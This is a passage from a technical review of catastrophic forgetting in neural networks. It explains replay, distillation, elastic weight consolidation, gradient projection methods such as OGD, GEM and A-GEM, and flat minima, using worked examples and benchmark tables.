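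The correction matters most when tasks conflict. In the compatible two-weight example, both losses reach zero at $(1,-1)$ for any positive $\lambda$, but in the contradictory example $\lambda$ determines the compromise between the tasks. Keeping a skill takes less training than acquiring it, so van de Ven and colleagues think replaying fairly small amounts of old data can be enough.

In reinforcement learning, replay also breaks up the correlation between neighbouring examples. A deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to play video games by predicting future reward, stores its recent experience and trains on random draws from it. Without this buffer, a batch of 32 would consist of consecutive steps. When the batch is drawn from a buffer of 100,000 steps, only about one batch in ten contains two steps that occurred within ten steps of each other.

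A buffer of recent play doesn't help with longer stretches on a single game. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, trained DQNs on sets of ten Atari games, one game at a time in random order. Although the games came back several times, networks with no protection beyond the buffer never learned to play more than one.

### Errors in the replayed loss

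For fixed weights, the loss on a random sample of old examples equals the loss on all the old data on average. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples, the average over 100 of them is typically off by about 0.1. But training fits the weights to those particular examples, and their loss soon falls below the loss on all the old data. Suppose the stored examples in the two-weight problem are slightly unrepresentative, with a loss of $\tfrac12(w_1-1.2)^2$. Training ends at $(1.2,-1.2)$, where the loss on the stored examples is zero but the true old loss is 0.02.

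Verwimp and colleagues asked why replay works when networks completely memorise small buffers. They trained on five tasks each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, storing 50 to 100 examples per task. Replay raised average accuracy over plain training by 60, 9 and 7 points respectively. They then measured the first task's loss along a straight line in weight space, from the network that had just learned that task to the network after later tasks. The loss rose steadily, with no hump separating two low-loss regions. So replay seems to work by keeping the network in the low-loss region it found for the first task, or at least on the edge of it.

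After training on later Mini-ImageNet tasks, the loss on stored examples from the first task was zero, but the loss on its test images had risen. Verwimp and colleagues trace this to the start of each new task, when the new examples dominate the updates, as they do in the stability gap. The weights move towards the new task's minimum until the loss on the buffer rises steeply, and they settle near that edge. A small buffer poorly approximates where the loss on the full old data starts to rise, so the weights can settle where that loss is already high.

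If this is right, a few extra steps on the buffer alone, after each task, should move the network away from the edge. Verwimp and colleagues tried it with three buffer sizes. These are the average accuracies, without and then with the extra steps:

| Benchmark | 100 stored examples | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.9% → 82.3% | 87.1% → 90.0% | 90.2% → 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.7% → 47.4% | 65.1% → 66.2% | 70.7% → 70.8% |
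| Mini-ImageNet | 25.7% → 29.8% | 39.7% → 42.3% | 46.6% → 47.4% |

The extra steps helped most with small buffers on MNIST and Mini-ImageNet, as the explanation predicts. The gains on CIFAR-10 were no larger than the variation between runs. Some of the improvement may have a simpler cause, because a buffer with equal shares for all tasks would undo the extra weight that ordinary batches give the newest task. Increasing the buffer from 100 to 1,000 examples helped far more than the extra steps, adding 17 to 24 points.

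The new data can also crowd out the old. Some methods hold the whole current task in memory and train on it repeatedly, while others hold only the latest batch. *Rethinking Memory in Continual Learning* (Zhang, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches with the same total storage and computation. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, plain replay reached 35.1% when it held the whole task and 44.6% with only the latest batch. For a simplified setting, the paper also proves an error bound that includes the mismatch between the stored data and everything seen so far. This mismatch shrinks as the current task takes up a smaller share of the memory.

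### Generated examples and old outputs

A generative model can replace the buffer. It learns to produce examples that resemble the old ones, and the network trains on these alongside the new data. This avoids storing the original examples, but van de Ven and colleagues note that good generators are hard to train, especially when their training data arrive in sequence. Generating the activity of a hidden layer is easier than generating images, but it works well only if the network has had some pretraining.

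Generated images still need labels. Usually a saved copy of the old network supplies them, so the new network learns to match its predecessor's answers. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore class most generated replay with distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another. As a way of estimating the old loss, distillation has the form

$$\hat L_{\text{old}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A} D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x),\,f_\theta(x)\big),$$

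where $\theta^*$ is the old weights, $A$ is a set of inputs called anchor points, and $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. For classifiers, $D$ is usually the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities, after dividing all the scores by a number called the temperature. Two scores of 4 and 0 give probabilities of 98% and 2%. At a temperature of 2 they give 88% and 12%, so the less likely answers have more influence.

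The quality of this estimate depends on the anchor points. Anthony Robins found in 1995 that random patterns could work for simple problems. Learning without forgetting (LwF) uses the new inputs as anchor points, so it needs no stored data. It tends to work when the old and new inputs have similar structure, as two sets of natural photographs do.

In the two-weight example, the network outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. Old inputs are $(1,0)$ with a target of 1, and new inputs are $(1,1)$ with a target of 0. Matching the old output on a stored old input adds the penalty $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$, which is exactly the old loss. But on a new input the old network outputs 1, which conflicts directly with the new target of 0. Training to match both stops halfway between them, at $(0.75,-0.25)$, with a new loss of 0.125 and an old loss of 0.031. In practice, LwF compares only the scores for old tasks or classes,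 which avoids this direct conflict but doesn't make new inputs a good substitute for old ones.

With suitable data, distillation can beat replay. *Lost or Hidden?* (2026) trained networks on two tasks made from CIFAR-10, with the task known at test time. Accuracy on the first task fell from 91.4% to 90.8% with LwF, a distillation method, and from 93.4% to 85.6% with DER++, which replays stored examples and also matches the old network's outputs on them.

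### Elastic weight consolidation

A weight penalty estimates the old loss without any examples, using only each weight's old value and a number for its importance. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived from Bayes' rule.

The derivation treats the weights as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. The usual losses are negative log-probabilities of the data, so a low loss means that the weights make the data likely. If the old and new data are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule says that

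$$\log p(\theta\mid D_{\text{old}},D_{\text{new}}) = \log p(D_{\text{new}}\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_{\text{old}}) - \log p(D_{\text{new}}\mid D_{\text{old}}).$$

The left side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given all the data. The first term on the right is minus the new loss, and the last doesn't depend on the weights. The remaining term, $\log p(\theta\mid D_{\text{old}})$, is the posterior from the old data, which now serves as the prior for the new data. It contains everything the old data imply about the weights.

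For a neural network, this posterior is much too complicated to store. EWC replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the old weights $\theta^*$. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so the objective becomes

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2.$$

Here $F_i$ is the precision (the inverse of the variance) that the Gaussian gives to weight $i$. EWC sets it to the corresponding diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix,

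$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ of a weight is the squared gradient of an answer's log-probability with respect to that weight, averaged over old inputs and over answers drawn from the network's own probabilities. At a good minimum, the Fisher information is close to the Hessian of the old loss, so EWC's penalty is roughly the curvature formula for forgetting, $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, without the terms that link one weight to another. Because $F_i$ is an average over old examples, Bayes' rule implies that the penalty's coefficient $\lambda$ equals the number of those examples if the new loss is a sum over examples. In practice, researchers normally tune $\lambda$.

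In the two-weight example, the Fisher information is 1 for $w_1$ and 0 for $w_2$. With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$, which equals the old loss, and training reaches $(1,-1)$. A uniform penalty of strength 1 on both weights stops at $(2/3,-1/3)$, where both losses are 0.056. Changing its strength lowers one loss but raises the other. At a strength of 10, the old loss is 0.003 and the new loss is 0.347.

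Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST digits with scrambled pixels. A uniform penalty strong enough to slow forgetting also stopped the network from learning the next version properly, while EWC slowed forgetting and still allowed the network to learn. EWC also allowed a single network to learn several Atari games. Giving the network the identity of each game, instead of having it infer this, helped only modestly.

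The diagonal is a serious simplification. If the order of the two tasks is reversed, the old loss is $\tfrac12(w_1+w_2)^2$, with the weights at $(0,0)$, and the new loss is $\tfrac12(w_1-1)^2$. The point $(1,-1)$ still solves both. The old loss now depends only on the sum of the weights, so $w_1$ can rise without increasing it if $w_2$ falls by the same amount. A diagonal penalty can't represent this. It penalizes changes to both weights equally, so training stops at $(0.5,0)$, with a loss of 0.125 on each task. Training with the full matrix would lead to $(1,-1)$, but for a million weights the matrix has a trillion entries. Some later methods compromise by keeping the links between weights in the same layer.

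Synaptic Intelligence, which Friedemann Zenke and colleagues published in 2017, computes importance during training instead of afterwards. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, describe it as tracking how much each weight contributes to the fall in the loss. The method then divides this contribution by the square of the distance the weight has moved. If $w_1$ went from 0 to 1 while the network learned the original old task, that change lowered the loss by 0.5. The importance of $w_1$ is then $0.5/1^2 = 0.5$, and the penalty is $0.5(w_1-1)^2$, which again matches the old loss exactly.

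### Errors in the importance estimates

Computing the Fisher information exactly requires a separate gradient for every possible answer to every example, so most implementations approximate it. Many use only the correct label. Popular libraries also sum the gradients over a batch before squaring them, so two examples with gradients of 1 and −1 cancel even though the weight matters to both.

Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared these shortcuts on CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with the task known at test time. Accuracy was 69.5% without a penalty, 84.9% with the exact calculation and about 83.3% with either shortcut. The exact calculation on 500 old examples per task gave 84.6%, so using fewer examples lost less accuracy than either shortcut. On MNIST, every version reached about 99%, but the best $\lambda$ differed by orders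 of magnitude. A study that copies $\lambda$ from a paper with a different implementation can therefore make EWC look much worse than it is. *Neural Succession* (2026) reports 52.6% for EWC on a task-incremental split of CIFAR-10, slightly below plain training at 53.6%. Implementation details may explain part of the gap between this EWC result and van de Ven's, though the networks and schedules may also differ.

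Liu and Chang identify a further problem, which is that EWC gives less protection to examples the network has learned better. When importance is computed from the correct label only, the importance of the output weights for class $c$ on an example of that class is proportional to $(1-p_c)^2$, where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to $c$. This is 0.25 when that probability is 50%, but only 0.0001 at 99%. To correct this, they reverse the signs of all the scores while computing importance, which gives the right answer a low probability and therefore a large gradient. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) generalises the diagnosis to other losses and proposes a different correction.

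The exact Fisher information has a milder version of this problem because it gives the correct curvature at the old solution, but the loss can curve differently farther away. For a choice between two classes, the exact value with respect to the right answer's lead over the other, in logits, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right answer. This is also the true curvature of the loss. At 99% it is 0.0099, because the loss is almost flat there. Suppose new training lowers the lead by 6, from 4.6 to −1.4. The loss rises by 1.61, but the quadratic penalty is only 0.18 with the exact value and 0.002 with the correct-label shortcut.

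### What exact Bayesian learning implies

EWC's errors come from approximating the posterior, so an exact Bayesian learner would not have them. Sanati and colleagues prove that such a learner never forgets by their measure, even if its model of the world is wrong. In a linear regression example, they present the same four observations in different orders. The exact Bayesian learner makes the same final predictions every time, but the order changes the predictions of gradient descent and of an approximate Bayesian learner whose Gaussian has a diagonal covariance.

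The exact learner gets the same stream as the others and uses each observation only once, yet it doesn't forget, so non-IID data can't be a sufficient cause of forgetting. The learners differ in the information they pass from one update to the next. The exact learner passes on its posterior, whose negative logarithm is, up to a constant, the sum of all past losses and the original negative log prior. It therefore keeps the old loss as a whole function, while SGD keeps only a single point, the current weights. Forgetting disappears when the missing term is supplied exactly, which supports the objective-mismatch account. This also narrows the second premise, because an update can use only current data and still account for the old data if the learner's state records enough about the old loss.

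That record can be large. For a linear model with $d$ weights, the exact posterior takes $d + d(d+1)/2$ numbers, which is 5 for two weights and about 500 billion for a million. Neural networks have no such compact formula.

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, tried to get close to the ideal with a very small network. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling from a posterior, on five two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs. When they trained on all five together, the network classified every test point correctly. To train in sequence, they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples from one task and used it as the prior for the next, but the network still forgot. They blame the fitting step, because the mixture left out regions of weight space needed for the next task.

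Exact inference doesn't guarantee good performance on old tasks either. In another of their examples, a learner estimates a single mean from data centred on −1 and then from data centred on 1. With 110 observations of each, its estimate ends near 0. With 20 old observations and 200 new ones, it ends near 0.82, far from the old data. Kessler and colleagues call this forgetting, but it doesn't count as forgetting under Sanati and colleagues' definition. Training on all the data at once would give the same answer. The tasks conflict because the model uses one mean for two groups, and no estimate of the old loss can fix that.

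### Local and global estimates

Lanzillotta and colleagues divide estimates of the old loss into local and global ones. A local estimate uses information about the network's weights at the end of the old task, $\theta^*$, and is accurate only near them. A global estimate doesn't depend on $\theta^*$. EWC is local because it measures curvature at $\theta^*$. Replay with randomly chosen examples is global, since a stored image and its label are equally valid whatever the network's current weights are. A global estimate can still be inaccurate, as a constant would be, and a good local estimate can be more accurate than replay from a small buffer as long as the weights stay close to $\theta^*$.

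A local method therefore relies on the solutions to successive tasks lying near each other. To test this, Lanzillotta and colleagues moved them apart by raising the learning rate from as low as 0.0001 to 0.1. The table gives forgetting in points, averaged over the two lowest and then the two highest rates:

| Method | Type | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
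| Replay | Global | 4.1 → 9.0 | 10.8 → 6.3 | 30.1 → 31.0 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | Global | 18.9 → 13.1 | 28.2 → 34.9 | 54.7 → 16.9 |
| EWC | Local | 18.5 → 22.7 | 36.3 → 36.1 | 48.8 → 60.8 |
| iCaRL | Local | not tested | 1.7 → 5.3 | 1.4 → 12.7 |

Lanzillotta and colleagues conclude that local methods always forget more at high learning rates, while global ones show no consistent trend. But EWC, a local method, showed flat forgetting on Split CIFAR-10. They classify Synaptic Intelligence as global because it updates its estimate as the network changes, which is debatable because the estimate is still a quadratic around the latest solution. A higher learning rate also moves the solutions apart and changes how well the network learns each task, and so how much it can forget.

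Lanzillotta and colleagues ran a better controlled experiment with iCaRL, which combines replay with distillation. iCaRL stores the images whose features best match the average for their class. The features come from the network at the end of the task, which makes the choice local. When they chose the images at random instead and changed nothing else, forgetting was almost the same at high and low learning rates.

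### Results on class-incremental benchmarks

Weight penalties do worst in class-incremental learning, where the network must choose among all the classes without knowing the task. Kessler and colleagues tested variational continual learning, a Bayesian relative of EWC, on Split MNIST. It scored 33.0%. Adding 200 stored examples per task raised this to 53.0%, though results varied widely between runs. Their method, which stores the same number of examples and models each class by its average features, scored 93.7%.

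*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) argues that better curvature estimates can't fix this. How a new example lowers the scores of the old classes depends on which units it activates. At any given weights, a penalty adds the same vector to the gradient for every example, so it can cancel this interference on average but not for each example. This argument must be incomplete, because the gradient from replayed examples doesn't depend on the new example either, and replay works much better than penalties.

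A simpler explanation is that the penalty approximates the old loss only near the old weights. At the end of the old task, the network assigns almost no probability to unseen classes on old images. The old loss is therefore nearly flat with respect to those classes' output weights, and EWC barely penalizes changes to them. When new training raises the new classes' scores on every image, the true old loss climbs steeply while the penalty hardly changes. Replayed images reveal the error immediately, because their loss is low only if the network scores each image's own class above the new ones.

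Recent results on CIFAR-100 also favour stored examples. With ten tasks of ten classes, *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) reports a final accuracy of 15.2% for LwF, which stores no examples. *What Must Replay Preserve?* (2026) reports 37.6% for DER++ with 500 stored images, an average of five per class. The training set-ups differed, so the gap is only approximate.

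*REDAR* (2026) compares several methods that combine stored images with distillation. The network first learns 50 classes together and then the other 50 in two, five or ten steps, which is easier than ten equal tasks. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data jointly | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| iCaRL | 60.3% | 52.0% | 45.4% |
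| PODNet | 67.5% | 61.8% | 59.2% |
| LUCIR | 66.9% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| *REDAR* | 67.6% | 64.4% | 61.5% |

The newest method is less than one point ahead of the best older one in every column, and with ten steps it is still 11 points below joint training.

Liu and Chang warn that comparing methods that store examples with methods that don't can mislead, since privacy rules or limited memory may rule out storage. On Split CIFAR-100, *Layers Matter* (2026) found that replay beat EWC in one common type of image network with buffers of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 images, but also that the two work together.

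### How much memory the old tasks need

A buffer of 1,000 examples holds 100 per task after ten tasks and only 10 per task after a hundred. EWC's memory doesn't have to grow at all, because a sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic. Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, ask whether any method can get by with a memory that grows more slowly than the number of tasks. For some problems, the answer is no. A learner that goes through $k$ tasks once needs at least on the order of

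$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\epsilon}$$

bits. Here $b$ is the number of bits per example, $\epsilon$ is the error allowed on each task, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the set of possible rules is. Learning one task takes roughly $d/\epsilon$ examples of $b$ bits each, so the bound is about the cost of keeping a separate training set for every task.

Most of the assumptions favor the learner. A single rule fits all the tasks perfectly, the learner can draw unlimited examples from the current task, and its final answer can be any function, not just one of the possible rules. The memory includes everything the learner keeps, even its weights. But the learner must do well on every task, and the theorem concerns a worst case that Chen and colleagues construct to prove it.

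In a simplified version of that case, each early task has its own region of points, and the learner sees only a few positive examples from it. In the last task, the learner sees only negative examples, all from the region of one early task. To classify the remaining points in that region, it needs the early task's positive examples. Because it can't tell in advance which region the last task will use, it must remember the positives from every early task. Remembering the long list of negatives instead would take about as much memory.

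With $c$ passes through the sequence, Chen and colleagues' algorithm replaces the factor $k/\epsilon$ with about $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}$, ignoring logarithmic terms. For 100 tasks and an error of 1%, $k/\epsilon$ is 10,000, and the new factor is 100 with four passes and 10 with eight. This is another reason why streams are so much easier when old tasks return.

*Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It proves that an optimal continual learner generally needs perfect memory of the past, and that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The paper offers this as the reason replay has generally outperformed weight penalties. But worst-case theorems don't show which method is better on photographs. In linear regression, for example, the exact posterior stays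 the same size however many tasks arrive. Whether a compact estimate of the old loss is good enough depends on how simple that loss is over the range of weights that later training will reach.

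## Restricting updates and separating parameters

Some methods prevent forgetting by restricting how each update can change the network or by giving each task its own weights. Their batch objective contains only the new loss, with no estimate of the old one, so they work only if they stop updates that lower the new loss from raising the old loss. This would make the fifth premise of the objective-mismatch account false.

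### Orthogonal gradient descent

A small change to the weights alters an old answer most if it follows the gradient of that answer, and hardly at all if it is at right angles to that gradient. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which Farajtabar and colleagues introduced, allows only changes at right angles:

1. After training on the old task, compute the gradient of the network's output for a sample of old inputs. For a classifier, use the score of the correct class.
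2. Subtract from each gradient its components along the earlier ones. This leaves a set of directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ at right angles to one another, which the method stores.
3. For each batch of new data, compute the gradient $g$ of the new loss and remove its component along every stored direction:

$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{g\cdot v_i}{v_i\cdot v_i}\,v_i.$$

4. Take the step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g$.
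5. At the end of the new task, add its own output gradients to the store.

The projected gradient $\tilde g$ never points against $g$, so a small enough step still lowers the new loss unless the projection has removed the whole gradient.

In the two-weight example, the old input is $(1,0)$, so the gradient of the old output is also $(1,0)$. At the start, the gradient of the new loss is $(1,1)$, and removing its component along $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,1)$. So only $w_2$ changes, and training goes straight from $(1,0)$ to $(1,-1)$ while the old loss stays at zero. The new loss falls more slowly than in ordinary descent. With a learning rate of 0.1, it is 0.061 after ten steps instead of 0.006.

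OGD also solves the reversed version of the example, where EWC's diagonal penalty left a loss of 0.125 on each task. The stored direction in that version is $(1,1)$, so the projected step raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount, which again leads to $(1,-1)$.

Farajtabar and colleagues store gradients of the outputs because gradients of the loss carry little information once the network has learned the old task. The gradient of the loss on an example is the gradient of the output multiplied by the error, which is close to zero by then, while the output still depends on the weights as much as before.

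They tested OGD on three sequences of five MNIST tasks. These are the accuracies on the first task after training on all five:

| Sequence | Plain SGD | EWC | A-GEM | OGD | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled pixels | 60.6% | 64.5% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 93.2% |
| Rotations from 0° to 40° | 62.9% | 61.9% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 92.1% |
| Split MNIST, task known | 88.2% | 90.2% | 92.9% | 98.6% | 99.6% |

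OGD came close to joint training only on Split MNIST, where each task had its own output layer.

Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that OGD causes no forgetting if the solutions to successive tasks lie close enough together for a quadratic approximation of the old losses to hold. In that case, its updates stay in directions where the average old loss is flat. EWC relies on the same approximation, but unlike OGD, it uses a penalty that allows some increase in the old loss in exchange for a lower new loss.

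The condition is hard to meet because the stored gradients were computed at the network's old weights and become inaccurate as the weights change. On 20 rotated MNIST tasks, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that OGD's average forgetting rose from 16 to 30 points when they raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, more than twice the increase for replay.

Storing gradients also takes a lot of space, because each one contains one number per weight. Farajtabar and colleagues stored 200 gradients per task for a network of about 90,000 weights. These gradients take over 100 times as much space as 200 MNIST images.

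### Running out of free directions

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) reduces this cost by protecting the inputs to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, the gradient over $n$ examples is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\,x_i^\top,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the error signal for example $i$. Every update is therefore a combination of the current inputs. If the method removes the part of an update that lies along the old inputs, the remaining change $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W\,x = 0$ for every old input $x$. The first layer then gives the same outputs for old data as before, so the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on through the network. Unlike OGD's guarantee, this holds for steps of any size.

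The guarantee is only approximate once the method compresses the old inputs into a few main directions. *Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026), which applies the same technique to gradients, keeps just enough directions to capture 95% of the gradients' squared length, so new training can still disturb the other 5%.

Each task uses up some of the available directions. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and every task needs 20 new directions. After five tasks, none are left, so training on the sixth can't change that layer. Hess and colleagues point out that these methods perform poorly or fail when the inputs of different tasks overlap substantially.

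In the two-weight example, projection slows learning when the new input is almost the same as the old one. If the new input is $(1, 0.1)$ with a target of 0.9, the point $(1,-1)$ still solves both tasks, but only $w_2$ can move after projection, and it has little influence on the new output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining error takes about 690 steps to halve, compared with seven when the new input is $(1,1)$. If the tasks contradict each other, so that the new loss is $\tfrac12w_1^2$, projection removes the whole gradient and the network learns nothing new.

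Full projection also prevents new training from improving performance on old tasks, because it removes the component of the update that would change old answers, whether for better or worse.

Later methods loosen the restriction. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) scores the importance of each stored direction, so that training can move the weights a little along the less important ones. This leaves more room for new learning but gives less protection against forgetting.

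Recent work has mainly tried to make projection practical for large models. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) keeps updates at right angles to the directions from past tasks and compresses the projected gradients to save memory. *Beyond Retention* (2026) argues that finding and storing the protected directions for all the weights of a large language model is infeasible, so it does this only for small LoRA add-ons. *Adaptive Budget Allocation for Orthogonal-Subspace Adapter Tuning in LLMs Continual Learning* (2025) reports that such constraints reduced forgetting in every task order tested, although the order affected which tasks were forgotten most. However, an add-on has far fewer directions to share between tasks than the full model.

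### Gradient episodic memory

Gradient episodic memory (GEM) stores old examples, as replay does, but uses them only to check updates. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) avoided training on the stored examples because they expected the network to overfit them. They also wanted to allow performance on old tasks to improve.

At each step, GEM computes the gradient $g$ on the new task and a gradient $g_k$ for every old task $k$ from its stored examples. If $g\cdot g_k \ge 0$ for every old task, a small step should not raise any old loss, so GEM uses $g$ unchanged. Otherwise it replaces $g$ with the closest vector $\tilde g$ that satisfies $\tilde g\cdot g_k \ge 0$ for every old task, which it finds by solving a small optimization problem with one variable per old task.

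GEM averaged 86% accuracy on 20 rotated MNIST tasks with a single pass through the data, compared with 53% for plain training. Its accuracy on earlier tasks was on average 5 points higher at the end of training than just after the network learned them, an improvement that OGD's constraint is not designed to allow.

Checking every old task at every step is slow. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced the separate checks with a single one. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, computes one gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a random batch of stored examples from all the old tasks. If $g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, the method removes the conflicting component:

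$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{g_{\text{ref}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

An update that doesn't conflict with the average of the old tasks' gradients can still harm individual tasks. Suppose the new gradient is $(1,1)$ and two old tasks have gradients of $(-1,0)$ and $(2,0)$. Their average, $(0.5,0)$, doesn't conflict with the new gradient, so A-GEM leaves the update unchanged, even though this raises the first task's loss. GEM changes the update to $(0,1)$, which protects the first task but gives up a larger improvement on the second. GEM therefore protects the worst-affected task better, but A-GEM can do better on average.

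Unlike OGD, both methods check gradients of the loss, and this difference matters most at the start of a new task. In the two-weight example, neither method restricts the first step, which lowers $w_1$ to 0.9 with a learning rate of 0.1. After that, only $w_2$ changes, and training ends at $(0.9,-0.9)$ with a loss of 0.005 on the old task.

This is much better than the 0.125 that plain training leaves, but it depends on the first step being small. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step reaches $(0.5,-0.5)$, where the new loss is zero. Training stops there, with an old loss of 0.125, before the constraint has any effect.

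### Why replay does better with the same examples

After the first step in the example, A-GEM holds the old loss at 0.005 but never brings it back to zero. Replay would, because it includes the old loss in the objective and pulls $w_1$ back to 1. GEM was meant to keep each old loss at or below its level at the end of the old task. But in practice it only checks that the next step won't raise the loss further, so after an increase, later steps only have to avoid exceeding the new level. Each step can still raise the loss, because the check uses gradients and ignores the loss's curvature.

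The fear of overfitting that motivated GEM also turned out to be exaggerated. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) compared replay and A-GEM with the same number of stored examples on a sequence of 17 CIFAR-100 tasks, training on each task's data once. Replay's average accuracy was 1.7 points higher with one stored example per class and more than 5 points higher with 13. Repeated training on these few examples still improved accuracy on other old images. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that the new data act as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting the stored examples too narrowly. GEM and A-GEM underfit the old data because they never train on the stored examples.

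Hess and colleagues also ran all these methods with the same number of stored examples, 100 per class, but with several passes through the data. These are the final accuracies at a learning rate of 0.1:

| Benchmark | New data only | A-GEM | GEM | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 52.8% | 65.2% | 91.8% | 91.9% |
| Domain CIFAR-100 | 35.9% | 36.1% | 17.6% | 48.6% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 1.5% | 22.8% |
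| Split Mini-ImageNet | 3.2% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 16.9% |

GEM matched replay on the rotated digits by the end of training, but its lowest accuracy during training averaged 43.6%, compared with 83.1% for replay. On the photographs, it did worse than training with no protection against forgetting, which shouldn't happen if the constraint only blocks harmful steps.

A setting called the margin, $\gamma$, probably explains much of this. In the usual implementation, whenever an update conflicts with an old task, GEM adds to it at least $\gamma$ times the gradient of every old task. With the standard value of 0.5, the method pushes the old losses down, somewhat as replay does, as well as blocking harmful changes. When Hess and colleagues varied the margin while also using replay, higher values helped slightly on the rotated digits. On Domain CIFAR-100, however, final accuracy was 47.2% with a margin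 of 0.05 but only 21.3% with 0.5. GEM's results on photographs are therefore weak evidence against constraints in general. A-GEM has no margin, so its results better show the effect of the constraint alone, which was almost nothing on the photographs.

### Flat minima

One can also train on the old task so that later changes do less harm, instead of restricting the new updates. If the old loss is flat around its minimum, the same movement of the weights raises it less. The limit on forgetting given earlier, $\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\|^2$, can be reduced by lowering the sharpest curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ or by shortening the distance $\|\Delta\|$ that the weights move.

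In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues tried to reduce forgetting with ordinary training techniques. Their "stable" networks used dropout, small batches and a high initial learning rate that they lowered after each task. Small batches and high learning rates tend to lead SGD to flatter minima. Dropout encourages the network to learn redundant features, so its answers on earlier tasks are sensitive to weight changes in fewer directions. This could help explain why dropout reduced forgetting in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments even when the best networks with dropout were smaller than the best without it.

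On sequences of 20 tasks, the stable networks did better than methods designed to prevent forgetting:

| Method | Scrambled MNIST | Rotated MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 44.4% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| EWC | 70.7% | 48.5% | 42.7% |
| A-GEM | 65.7% | 55.3% | 50.7% |
| Replay | 72.4% | 69.2% | 46.9% |
| "Stable" training | 80.1% | 70.8% | 59.9% |
| Joint training | 86.5% | 87.3% | 64.8% |

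The comparison favours the stable networks, because A-GEM and replay could store only one example per class from each task, and none of the other methods used the stable networks' training techniques, which the paper says can be combined with other methods.

A falling learning rate also reduces forgetting without making any minimum flatter. In one of the paper's five-task examples, the rate started at 0.25 and was multiplied by 0.4 after each task. By the fifth task it was 0.0064, about an eighth of the constant rate in the ordinary network. This limited how far the weights could move, and accuracy on the current task fell slightly.

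A smaller experiment with two scrambled-pixel tasks separates these effects better. With ordinary training on both tasks, the network's score on the first task fell by 19.4 points. Using the stable techniques for only the first task reduced this drop to 4.8 points, using them for only the second reduced it to 12.5, and using them for both reduced it to 1.6. The large benefit from changing only the first task's training can't come from smaller steps on the second, so it supports the idea that the kind of minimum reached on the first task matters. It doesn't prove that flatness is responsible, because dropout also changes the network in other ways.

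Lanzillotta and colleagues add that flat minima limit forgetting only while the weights stay near them, so a long sequence of very different tasks could still cause a lot of it.

### Separate parameters for each task

The most direct way to stop new training from changing old answers is to freeze every weight those answers depend on. *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) adds a new network, called a column, for each task and freezes the earlier columns. The new column receives their hidden activations as additional input, so it can reuse old features without altering them.

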